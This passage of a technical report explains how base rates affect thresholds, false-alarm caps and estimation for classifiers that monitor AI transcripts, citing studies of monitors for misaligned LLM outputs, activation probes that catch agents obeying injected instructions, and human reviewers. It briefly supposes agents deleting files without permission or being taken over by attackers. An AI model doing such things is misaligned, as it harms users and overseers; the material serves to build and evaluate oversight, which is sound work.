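A cap on the false-alarm rate limits the number of false alarms at every base rate, and when positives are rare, it also limits the total number of flags. But it does not control precision. With a 1% cap, precision falls from 81% to 3.6% as the base rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

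As the last column of the table shows, a company that keeps the same cap everywhere acts as if a miss were 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm in one population and 70 times as bad in another. This can still be sensible if the company is limited by how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. But it is hard to choose well between an α of 5%, 1% or 0.1% without some idea of the base rate and the costs.

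Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured how the base rate affects the precision of a phishing and spam filter. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, the filter's precision was 99.4% on a test set in which about half the emails were unwanted. When they reduced the share of unwanted emails to 2%, precision fell to 77.6%.

### Comparing detectors at very low false-positive rates

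Caps on the FPR are also useful for comparing classifiers. One proposal for detectors of misaligned AI behaviour borrows a convention from research on privacy attacks, which try to learn about the people whose data trained a model. Privacy researchers report the TPR at very low FPRs, such as 0.1% and 0.001%, and plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes so that this region is visible. The AUROC may be the same for a serious attack, which confidently exposes one person in a thousand and guesses about everybody else, and a minor one, which does slightly better than chance on everyone.

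Two invented detectors show how much an AUROC can leave out. In both, negatives have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of positives have mean 3.3 and standard deviation 1 for detector A, and mean 5.2 and standard deviation 2 for detector B.

| | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 58% | 17% |
| Detector B | 99% | 85% | 68% |

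*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) follows a milder version of the convention by reporting catch rates at three false positive rates (FPRs). A safety classifier on its own catches 33.7% of misaligned responses at an FPR of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. The researchers also combined it with two detectors of unusual inputs, separately and together, and a different combination performed best at each FPR. A ranking at 2% may therefore not hold at 0.5%, so developers should compare detectors at the FPR their reviewers can handle.

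Verifying an FPR below 0.001% would take about 300,000 negatives, even without a single false alarm.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the safe cases in a sample will, by chance, flag more than 1% of future safe cases about half the time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to allow for this, both from a family of methods called risk control.

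The milder method keeps the FPR within the cap on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. With n safe cases in the sample, the threshold may flag k of them only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. For 1,000 safe cases and a cap of 1%, that allows up to nine false alarms. The stricter method requires, for example, 95% confidence that the FPR of the chosen threshold is within the cap. For the same sample and cap, an exact binomial calculation then allows only four false alarms.

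If the sample is too small, no threshold meets the stricter standard. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of safe cases as ln δ/ln(1 − α), where α is the cap and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With δ = 5%, a cap of 5% requires at least 59 independent safe cases, even if none triggers an alarm, a cap of 1% requires 299, and a cap of 0.1% requires 2,995. In one of Gao's experiments, on a monitor with an AUROC of 0.874, only 23 safe cases were available, too few even for a cap of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold.

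Neither method uses the unsafe cases or the base rate, so the guarantee still holds when only the base rate changes, but it can fail if the safe cases themselves change.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on monitors that follow a language model's output step by step and raise an alarm the first time the estimated safety falls below the threshold. The outputs were solutions to maths problems and responses to harmful requests. On new data from the same distribution, both methods kept the FPR within the cap. A more complicated alternative exceeded caps of 5% and 10% for one of the models.

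But the detection rate varied between data sets. Nearly all harmful outputs triggered an alarm in one, for which the researchers had a specially trained classifier, but fewer than 80% did in another. A developer who cares more about misses can apply the same methods to unsafe cases and cap the miss rate instead, though this leaves the FPR uncontrolled.

### Whether realised rates stayed within budget

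Bista and colleagues compared the milder kind of guarantee with the ordinary practice of choosing a threshold from a validation set, using a target FPR of 1% for both. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the ordinary threshold wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, while the threshold with a guarantee flagged 0.8%. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so moving the threshold from one score to the next added or removed a large block of emails. The gap between 4.0% and the 1% target is too large to be chance in a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the most likely cause is how the ordinary method treated tied scores.

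Coarse scores also limit what a guarantee can achieve. GPT-4o gave ten different scores, and the share of unwanted emails it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4% under the guarantee. The researchers would not use it at this cap. Averaging three runs, with some randomness in the model's answers, produced finer scores and raised the share to 73.2%.

*PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns when an AI agent's work is heading for failure, had a similar problem. With a budget of 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 monitors never raised an alarm. Successful agents had reached the highest risk level so often that raising alarms only at that level would still have exceeded the budget. A monitor that never raises an alarm is always within budget, so meeting the budget means little without the TPR. In the most successful setting, the monitor caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. Another setting slightly exceeded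 the budget, with 11.2% false alarms.

New sources of data caused larger overruns. Bista and colleagues set thresholds on legitimate emails from one collection and tested them on another. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used seven models that classify images, alone or with a text request, as safe or unsafe. They set thresholds on one benchmark's training data, then tested them on held-out data from that benchmark and on a second benchmark.

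| | Target FPR | Realised on similar data | Realised on a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bista and colleagues, BERT | 1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Same study, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% and 0.8% |
| Same study, GPT-4o | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0% and 1.7% |
| Weng and colleagues, average of seven models | 5% | 5.4% to 6.0% | 16.2% to 17.4% |

Calibrating the probabilities on the first benchmark did not prevent the overrun that Weng and colleagues found. With calibrated scores, the false positive rate on the second benchmark was 17.4% to 19.5%.

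Gao found a similar overrun for monitors that read an AI agent's internal activations to predict whether it will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it is working with. Thresholds set for a target of 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. At a target of 5%, one monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned to require at least 40 such cases, and so considers the test too small to settle how well the monitors detect attacks.

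Gao's experiment also shows that a developer must decide what counts as one case. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. A company that measures its FPR per message but pays its reviewers per conversation can exceed its budget many times over, even if the data doesn't change.

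How well a threshold works on new data depends on how much they differ from the data used to set it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studies a 2% limit on violations in the tool calls of AI agents. Violations became more frequent as this difference grew. One type of threshold kept violations within the limit until the total variation distance reached about 0.41. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formal guarantee did not cover new sets of tools, even where violations happened to stay within the limit.

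A test set with only harmful requests cannot show whether the false positive rate (FPR) has exceeded its intended limit. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a language model's internal states while the model writes, with a threshold set to flag at most 10% of safe cases in the calibration data. On two collections of harmful requests, the monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 47% to 74% of requests. Those figures are hard to interpret without the FPR on new safe requests, because a threshold that had become too low would also raise them.

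When positives are rare, a company can check whether the FPR is far above its intended level without labelling any transcripts. If at most 1% of transcripts are unsafe and the FPR is actually 5%, the classifier will flag no more than about 6% of all transcripts, apart from chance variation. If it flags 17%, the FPR must be at least 16%.

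## Whether scores stay the same when the base rate changes

All three views assume that a classifier's error rates are the same on the test set as in the population where it is used, although a cap on the FPR requires this only for negatives. In 2005, the journal *Machine Learning* published an exchange about when this assumption is reasonable.

### Golf and fluorescent tubes

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warn that a ROC curve may not predict performance at a new base rate if the classes contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or if the class depends causally on the features. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, describe Webb and Ting's example of causal dependence, a golfer who plays only if the weather is pleasant and he has no other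 commitments.

Suppose a classifier sees only the weather and predicts that a golfer will play on every pleasant day. Half of all days are pleasant, and the golfer is free on half of them, whatever the weather. The table shows two ways he could come to play more often.

| | Base rate of golf | TPR | FPR | Probability of golf on a pleasant day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 100% | 33% | 50% |
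| 80% of days are pleasant | 40% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| He is free on 80% of days | 40% | 100% | 17% | 80% |

The base rate rises to 40% in both cases, but the false positive rate doubles in one and halves in the other. Elkan's correction uses only the old probability and the two base rates, so it gives the same wrong answer, 67%, for a pleasant day in both cases.

Fawcett and Flach accept this criticism for domains like golf, where the features cause the class, but argue that in others the class causes the features. In one of their examples, a factory coats fluorescent tubes with hot vapour and then tests them. An underheated vapour leaves an uneven coating, which produces abnormal test readings. As the heating elements age, they underheat more often, so defects become more common but look the same as before. The tests should then catch the same share of defective tubes. (The elements could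 also start to fail in some new way, and then the TPR might change.)

Unsafe behaviour by AI models can resemble either example. Deleting files without permission is like golf, because a transcript is unsafe if the agent deletes files and has no permission. Unsafe transcripts become more common if users assign more clean-up work or grant permission less often, but for a classifier that reacts mainly to deletions, the first change raises the FPR and the second lowers it. An agent that an attacker has taken over is more like a faulty tube, since the takeover causes the suspicious behaviour. If attackers use the same methods more often, the base rate rises but the takeovers look the same. However, if a developer writes or provokes extra unsafe cases for a test set, those cases may differ from the ones in ordinary use.

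### Subclasses that change at different rates

Fawcett and Flach concede that even where the class causes the features, the TPR or FPR can change if one subclass grows faster than the rest of its class. In mobile phone fraud, for example, legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters may also fall into several groups.

Suppose half of the unsafe transcripts in a test set are blatant and half are subtle. The classifier catches 95% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones, so its TPR is 67.5%. In ordinary use, 10% of unsafe transcripts are blatant and 90% are subtle. The TPR is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45.5%. The classifier catches each kind as often as before, but it now misses 545 of every 1,000 unsafe transcripts instead of 325.

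The base rate and the TPR could both fall because the developer has trained the AI model to behave better. If blatant and subtle cases each made up 0.5% of transcripts, and training removed eight-ninths of the blatant ones but none of the subtle ones, the base rate would fall from 1% to 0.56% and the TPR from 67.5% to 45.5%. Anyone who used the old TPR to estimate the new base rate from the share of flagged transcripts would underestimate it.

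The change in the mix also moves the best threshold, in a direction that depends on the costs. If the scores of safe transcripts are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 1.64 gives an FPR of 5%. The catch rates above follow if blatant cases have a mean of 3.29 and subtle ones a mean of 1.39, with the same standard deviation. At a base rate of 1%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls from 2.03 to 1.89 when subtle cases become the majority. If both errors are equally bad, it rises from 3.20 to 3.54, because most unsafe transcripts with scores that high are blatant, and when there are fewer blatant cases, a high score is weaker evidence that a transcript is unsafe.

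Safe transcripts have subclasses too. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 21% of transcripts in which an agent deletes files with permission and 1% of all other safe ones. The FPR is 5% if permitted deletions make up 20% of safe transcripts, and 11% if they make up half. When unsafe transcripts are rare, that increase more than doubles the reviewers' work.

A developer can reduce the problem by reporting the TPR and FPR for each subclass, so that users can recompute the totals for their own mix. This works only for subclasses the developer has thought of.

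### How medical tests vary with prevalence

Medical researchers have checked whether a test's sensitivity and specificity change with disease prevalence by comparing studies of the same test. Of 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies, 8 showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Some of the changes were large. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as the share of patients with a clot rose from a quarter to 82%.

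A larger data set, with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, shows a similar pattern. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected a sick patient were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it cleared a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. For a test that starts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, these ratios imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81%, so the FPR would nearly double, from 10% to about 19%.

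One explanation is that disease often has degrees of severity. Where more people are sick, the sick may be sicker, and more of the healthy may be close to the limit. The earlier model of continuous severity produces the same pattern. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 1, measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit and the threshold are both 2. Raising mean severity from 0 to 1 then raises the base rate from 2.3% to 15.9%, the TPR from 73% to 78% and the FPR from 2.1% to 7.3%. The same could happen with unsafe behaviour if a new AI model is slightly more reckless in everything it does.

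But the association between prevalence and measured accuracy may be partly due to errors in the reference test, which decides who counts as sick. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies with 500 patients each and prevalences from 10% to 90%. When the reference test was perfect, the correlation between prevalence and estimated sensitivity was close to zero. When it made mistakes, that correlation was about 0.86, and the correlation between prevalence and estimated specificity was −0.94 or stronger. In both simulations, the true accuracy of the test under study did not depend on prevalence.

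For example, suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, while the reference test correctly identifies 80% of sick people and 95% of healthy people, and the two tests err independently. At a prevalence of 10%, over a third of the people who test positive on the reference test are healthy. Most of them correctly test negative on the test under study, but these results are counted as misses, so its measured sensitivity is only 61%. At a prevalence of 50%, its measured sensitivity is 85%.

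The effect is much larger for rare behaviour. If reviewers label ordinary transcripts with the same error rates as this reference test, and 0.1% of transcripts are unsafe, a classifier with a true TPR of 90% will appear to catch 11% of unsafe transcripts. The company might conclude that its classifier had stopped working, even though labelling errors caused the low figure.

Lu and colleagues also found that sensitivity can change with prevalence even when the reference test is perfect. If a patient characteristic makes the test less sensitive and the disease more likely, sensitivity falls as prevalence rises (a correlation of −0.60). We cannot tell from the medical comparisons how much imperfect labels and differences in severity each contribute, because either could produce rising sensitivity and falling specificity. This matters when choosing a threshold, because the true TPR and FPR may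 carry over if the labels are at fault but may not if the patients differ.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

Many companies have people review what a classifier flags, and the reviewers' error rates can also change with the base rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search images somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. The participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

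In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in which people searched for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. These are the results for ten participants who could not correct their answers. The last column gives the threshold calculated from the error rates, assuming that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for images with and without a tool.

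| Images with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Implied threshold, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 2.46 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 2.85 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.24 |

The implied separation between the two kinds of image is 3.7 standard deviations in every row. On this reading, the participants could tell the images apart equally well throughout but required stronger evidence as tools became rarer. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, if the penalties for misses and false alarms stay fixed, the fall from 50% to 2% should raise the threshold by (ln 49)/3.7, or about 1.04. The participants raised it by 0.78.

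A meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, supports this reading. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, people used a much stricter threshold when targets were rare, by 1.80 times the standard deviation between participants. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

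Feedback after every answer made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. In some experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead widen a category as its members become rarer. Reviewers who never learn whether they were right might therefore start to count milder behaviour as unsafe.

Some researchers dispute that people miss rare targets because they set a stricter threshold. Fleck and Mitroff let ten other participants correct their previous answer, and the miss rates fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. They conclude that people often notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key. But with so few participants, the lack of a significant difference between 4% and 10% is weak evidence that prevalence no longer mattered. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*,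 blame lapses of attention.

The effect also appears outside quick laboratory tasks. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. They may also have read more carefully in the session for other reasons, such as knowing they were in a study.

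Searchers can miss rare kinds of target most often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

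Reviewers see only flagged transcripts, so the prevalence they encounter is the classifier's precision. At the company in the first section, 94.7% of flagged transcripts were unsafe in the balanced set, but 1.8% were in ordinary use. Suppose its reviewers catch 93% of the unsafe transcripts they see when these are common and 70% when they are rare, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Even if the classifier's TPR stays at 90%, the share of all unsafe transcripts caught by both the classifier and a reviewer falls from 84% to 63%. A higher threshold that lowered the classifier's TPR to 80% could raise that share to 72% if the gain in precision led reviewers to catch 90% of the unsafe transcripts they see. Reading a transcript takes much longer than scanning an image, so the actual figures could be quite different.

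A company can also mix known unsafe transcripts into the reviewers' work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback, either spread out or in one block, helped the students find more of the other Ts. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each appeared among the added trials, so planted transcripts should resemble the unsafe behaviour that reviewers need to catch. Planting cases may not be better than having two people check each one, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no improvement in sensitivity over such double screening.

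### When the threshold changes the base rate

So far the base rate has changed for reasons unrelated to the threshold, but the threshold can also change the base rate. People may cheat less if they expect an audit, or behave worse if they learn that a filter is lax. In such cases, it is not enough to measure the base rate first and then choose the threshold.

Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, models this as a game. The designer announces a rule. Each person then decides whether to comply with some standard, at a private cost, and the classifier sees a noisy score and gives or withholds a reward. The positive class here is people who comply. Complying raises the chance of a reward from the FPR to the TPR, so a person complies if

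r(TPR − FPR) ≥ personal cost,

where r is the value of the reward. The bracket is Youden's J. If the aim is to make as many people comply as possible, the best threshold is therefore the one that maximises J, where the likelihood ratio is 1. This is an argument for J that has nothing to do with comparing AI models.

The result is different if the designer wants the most accurate classifier. Penn proves that the most accurate rule is either an ordinary threshold or a reversed one, which rewards people with scores below a cut-off. In her example, scores have a mean of 1 for people who comply and 0 for people who do not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reward is worth 5, and the cost of complying is normally distributed with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the two rules she compares and two simpler ones.

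| Rule | Share who comply | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores above 0.5 (highest J) | 88% | 69% |
| Reward scores above −0.1 (most accurate ordinary threshold) | 81% | 79% |
| Reward nobody | 23% | 77% |
| Reward scores below −1.4 (most accurate reversed threshold) | 13% | 80% |

The reversed rule gives people a small incentive not to comply. Most people then don't comply, so the classifier can be correct about 80% of the time by refusing nearly everyone. The reversed rule gains only about one percentage point in accuracy, but 13% of people comply instead of 81%. A designer who cares about behaviour should therefore include compliance in the objective, because accuracy doesn't measure whether most people comply.

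In the same example, repeatedly updating the threshold to suit the latest base rate never settles on one value. Suppose a designer starts with a threshold of 0.5, at which 88% comply. If the base rate stayed at 88%, the most accurate threshold would be −1.47. But that threshold rewards nearly everyone, so compliance falls to 33%. The designer then raises the threshold to 1.19, compliance rises to 78%, and the next update lowers the threshold again. Only a threshold of about −0.41 is best for the base rate it produces, but its accuracy is 75%, lower than that of rewarding nobody.

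The base rate still matters, but the designer needs to know what it would be at each threshold, which is harder to find out than the current rate. Penn assumes that the designer knows the distribution of personal costs and that people know the rule and how the scores work. In practice, a company might have to change the threshold in small steps and watch how users respond.

Penn also keeps the distribution of scores within each class fixed. But users can respond to a filter by rewording a forbidden request instead of giving it up, which lowers the TPR without necessarily changing the base rate. A company that sees fewer flags after tightening its filter therefore cannot conclude from the flags alone that misuse has fallen.

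## Whether an unknown base rate can be estimated after deployment

Flag counts contain information about the base rate if the company knows its classifier's error rates and they have not changed. If the company can estimate the base rate π from its own traffic, it can apply Elkan's correction and set the threshold for its actual population, in line with the first view. Otherwise, it has to plan for worst cases or cap the FPR.

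### Correcting the flag rate

The share of cases that a classifier flags is TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π). Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it adjusted count. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) dates such solutions to the 1960s or earlier.

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and flags 1.08% of transcripts. The formula gives a base rate of 0.08/79, or about 0.1%. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on the small difference between the flag rate and the FPR. If the true FPR is 0.9%, the same flag rate implies a base rate of 0.23%. If it is 1.1%, the formula gives −0.03%, which is impossible for a base rate.

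Errors of this size are normal, because a false positive rate of 1% measured on 10,000 labelled safe transcripts has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Estimating a base rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 points would take about 400,000 safe transcripts, and the false positive rate would have to be almost exactly the same in testing and in use. The true positive rate matters much less. A value of 70% would change the estimate only to 0.12%, and a value of 90% only to 0.09%.

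The formula works well for common targets. At a base rate of 10%, the same classifier flags 8.9% of transcripts, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR moves the estimate only to 9.9% or 10.1%.

Even when the estimate of π is poor, the flag rate and the TPR give a useful upper limit. Correct flags cannot outnumber all flags, so π is at most the flag rate divided by the TPR, here 1.35%. This limit does not depend on the FPR, but it fails if the TPR has dropped. Someone who wants to guard against the worst base rate can use it as the top of the range of base rates they consider.

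Tasche also points out that comparing estimates of π from different thresholds can test the assumptions. Under base-rate shift, the estimates should all be the same, apart from sampling error. If they clearly differ, something other than the base rate has probably changed.

### The confusion-matrix method

Lipton and colleagues extend the idea to any number of classes. Their method starts from a confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of true class and verdict occurs in a labelled set. In the company's balanced set, 45% of transcripts are unsafe and flagged, 5% are unsafe and passed, 2.5% are safe and flagged, and 47.5% are safe and passed.

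The next step is to run the classifier on unlabelled transcripts from ordinary use, where it flags 5.085% and passes 94.915%. The method then looks for two weights, w₁ for unsafe transcripts and w₀ for safe ones, that would turn the old shares into the new ones:

0.45·w₁ + 0.025·w₀ = 0.05085

0.05·w₁ + 0.475·w₀ = 0.94915.

The solution is w₁ = 0.002 and w₀ = 1.998. Unsafe transcripts are 0.002 times as common as in the balanced set, so the base rate is 0.002 × 50% = 0.1%. With two classes, this method always gives the same base rate as Rogan and Gladen's. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the classifier for the new population.

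The method assumes base-rate shift and needs labelled examples of every class that occurs in use. The equations must also have a single solution, which for two classes means that the TPR and FPR differ. The method can still work if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. It needs more data the closer the TPR is to the FPR, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the matrix can amplify slight errors in it.

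Detecting a change in the base rate is easier than estimating the new rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the mix of a classifier's verdicts changes if and only if the base rates do. An ordinary statistical test comparing the verdicts before and after deployment can therefore detect a shift. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, the test was more sensitive when the classifier was better.

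### The expectation-maximisation method

Counting flags discards the difference between a score just above the threshold and a much higher one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves. The problem came up when they were classifying land cover from remote-sensing images, as Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*. Their procedure has four steps:

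1. Guess a base rate, for instance the one in the training data.
2. Use Elkan's formula to convert the probability of each new case to the guessed base rate.
3. Average the converted probabilities over all new cases, and take this average as the next guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

The procedure works because correct probabilities average to the base rate. If the guess is too high, the converted probabilities average less than the guess, so the next guess is lower. The final value is the base rate that makes the observed data most probable.

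Suppose the company knows only whether the classifier flagged each transcript. In its balanced set, 94.7% of flagged transcripts and 9.5% of unflagged ones are unsafe. The estimate of the unsafe share in ordinary use starts at 50%, falls to 13.9%, 5.4%, 3.1% and 2.2% over the first four rounds, and settles at 0.1% after a few hundred. Tasche notes that with two classes it is more efficient to solve directly for the value at which the estimate stops changing.

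The method assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated, as well as assuming base-rate shift. Saerens and colleagues report that it estimated base rates better than the standard procedure they compared it with, and that correcting the probabilities always improved accuracy when the base rate had changed. However, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) cites a later finding that naively applied maximum-likelihood estimation, the approach behind this method, does worse than the confusion-matrix method. Naive maximum-likelihood estimation treats the classifier's outputs as the true probabilities, while the confusion matrix only records how often each verdict occurs.

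The estimate is never negative. It is zero whenever the likelihood ratios of the new cases average 1 or less. An estimate of zero is no more reliable than one of −0.03%, although it looks more sensible.

### Tests under three kinds of shift

Tasche tested the estimators on two classes whose scores were normally distributed, with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier examples. The training set had 10,000 cases, half of them positive, and each test set had 10,000 cases and a different base rate. In one series of tests, only the base rate changed. In another, the distributions within each class also changed, but each score kept its likelihood ratio. In the last series, the scores also became weaker evidence, so a score that used to have a likelihood ratio of 100 now had one of 10.

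| What changed | Estimator | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | Uncorrected flag rate | 16.4% | 19.1% | 22.9% |
| | Adjusted count | −0.1% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| | Expectation-maximisation | 0.7% | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| Distributions too, same likelihood ratios | Adjusted count | −1.4% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| | Expectation-maximisation | 0.7% | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| Distributions too, weaker evidence | Adjusted count | 14.0% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
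| | Expectation-maximisation | 12.7% | 15.1% | 19.5% |

Each figure comes from a single sample, so small differences may be due to chance. The large errors in the last two rows are systematic, because even with unlimited data the two methods would estimate a true rate of 1% as 15.8% and 13.1%.

Tasche then adjusted the threshold to each estimate, treating both kinds of error as equally bad, and measured accuracy in the tests where only the base rate changed. At a true rate of 10%, both corrected estimates gave 92.7% accuracy, compared with about 93.0% for the exact base rate and about 84% for the balanced threshold. At a true rate of 1%, expectation-maximisation gave 99.05%, barely above the 99% from never flagging anything. So when only the base rate changes, using an estimated rate is almost as accurate as using the known one.

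He does not report accuracy for the other shifts, but we can calculate the thresholds. In the last series, the estimated base rate of 13.1% gives a threshold of 1.95. The true rate is 1%, and the best threshold for it is 5.60 because the scores have become weaker evidence. Knowing the true rate would raise the threshold only to 3.30, since the company would still be using the old likelihood ratios.

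Even when only the base rate changed, one estimator in the study put a true rate of 10% at 0.4%. In the last series, it put the same rate at 9.2%, much closer than the other two estimators did. A developer who chose an estimator because it did well on one shifted data set could easily have chosen this one.

More unlabelled data would not solve the problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, proves that no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities in a new population using only old labels and new unlabelled cases, unless it assumes something about how the two populations are related. In the paper's example, two new populations have identical scores, but the same probabilities are perfectly calibrated in one and off by 50 percentage points in the other.

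Using the correct base rate also doesn't help when a classifier's scores carry no information about the class. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, corrected a classifier's scores using the true class shares in a new data source, but the classifier still found none of the cases in the highest risk class. On another source, where the scores were informative, the correction raised precision from 25% to 37% and lowered recall from 34% to 25%, as expected when the target is rarer.

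### Labelling transcripts from ordinary use

Labelling cases from the population in use makes it possible to estimate the base rate without assuming base-rate shift. The simplest method is to label a random sample and count the positives. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of positives in the sample. About eight positives are enough to estimate the base rate within roughly a factor of two, with 95% confidence, and 25 give a standard error of about a fifth of the base rate.

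| Base rate | Labels needed to rule it out if none are positive | Labels for about 8 positives | Labels for about 25 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 800 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 80,000 | 250,000 |

An estimate of the base rate that is within a factor of two is often accurate enough for choosing a threshold, because an error of that size adds few misclassifications. A few days of labelling may therefore be enough when the base rate is 1%, but at 0.01% few companies could afford to label a large enough random sample.

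Labelling only flagged transcripts is much cheaper. In the example with a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 0.1%, about 7.4% of flagged transcripts are unsafe. If reviewers label 1,000 of them, they will find about 74 unsafe ones. The company can then calculate

π = flag rate × precision / TPR = 1.08% × 7.4% / 80% = 0.1%.

The standard error from sampling is about 11% of the estimate, and a random sample would need about 80,000 labels to match that. The calculation also doesn't use the test-set FPR, which caused the trouble in the Rogan–Gladen formula, because reviewers count the false alarms directly. Occasional labelling errors also matter less, because they hardly change the precision among flagged transcripts, whereas they can double an estimate from a random sample when positives are rare.

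The TPR is the least reliable input to this estimate. If it has fallen to 40% in ordinary use, perhaps because unsafe behaviour has become subtler, the true base rate is twice the estimate. Only labels for unflagged transcripts can reveal such a drop.

Sampling both flagged and unflagged transcripts, and weighting each group's result by its share of traffic, gives an estimate of the base rate that needs neither the TPR nor the FPR. With 10,000 labels, the best split in this example is about 1,700 flagged and 8,300 unflagged transcripts. This gives a standard error of 0.017 percentage points, compared with 0.032 for a random sample of the same size, which would need about 35,000 labels to be as precise. The gain is modest because a fifth of all unsafe transcripts are among the 99% that the classifier passed. If most of these score just below the threshold, sampling more heavily there would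 reduce the error further, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection and the weights account for the unequal chances.

### Resetting the threshold with a handful of labels

Some developers use new labels to choose the threshold directly, without estimating the base rate. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests this with a detector of alignment failures in AI models. On 31 benchmarks, ten random labels closed most of the gap in F1 between the default threshold and the best possible one. Much of the gain from resetting the threshold came from four benchmarks on which the detector ranked cases very well (AUROC 0.963) but flagged too few at the default threshold. On some other benchmarks the new threshold failed, even though 12% to 51% of their cases were positive.

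In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. They trained a probe on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another, where only 13% of video windows contained the necessary evidence. The probe still ranked the windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, but it classified over 99% of them as sufficient, so its accuracy was 13.8%.

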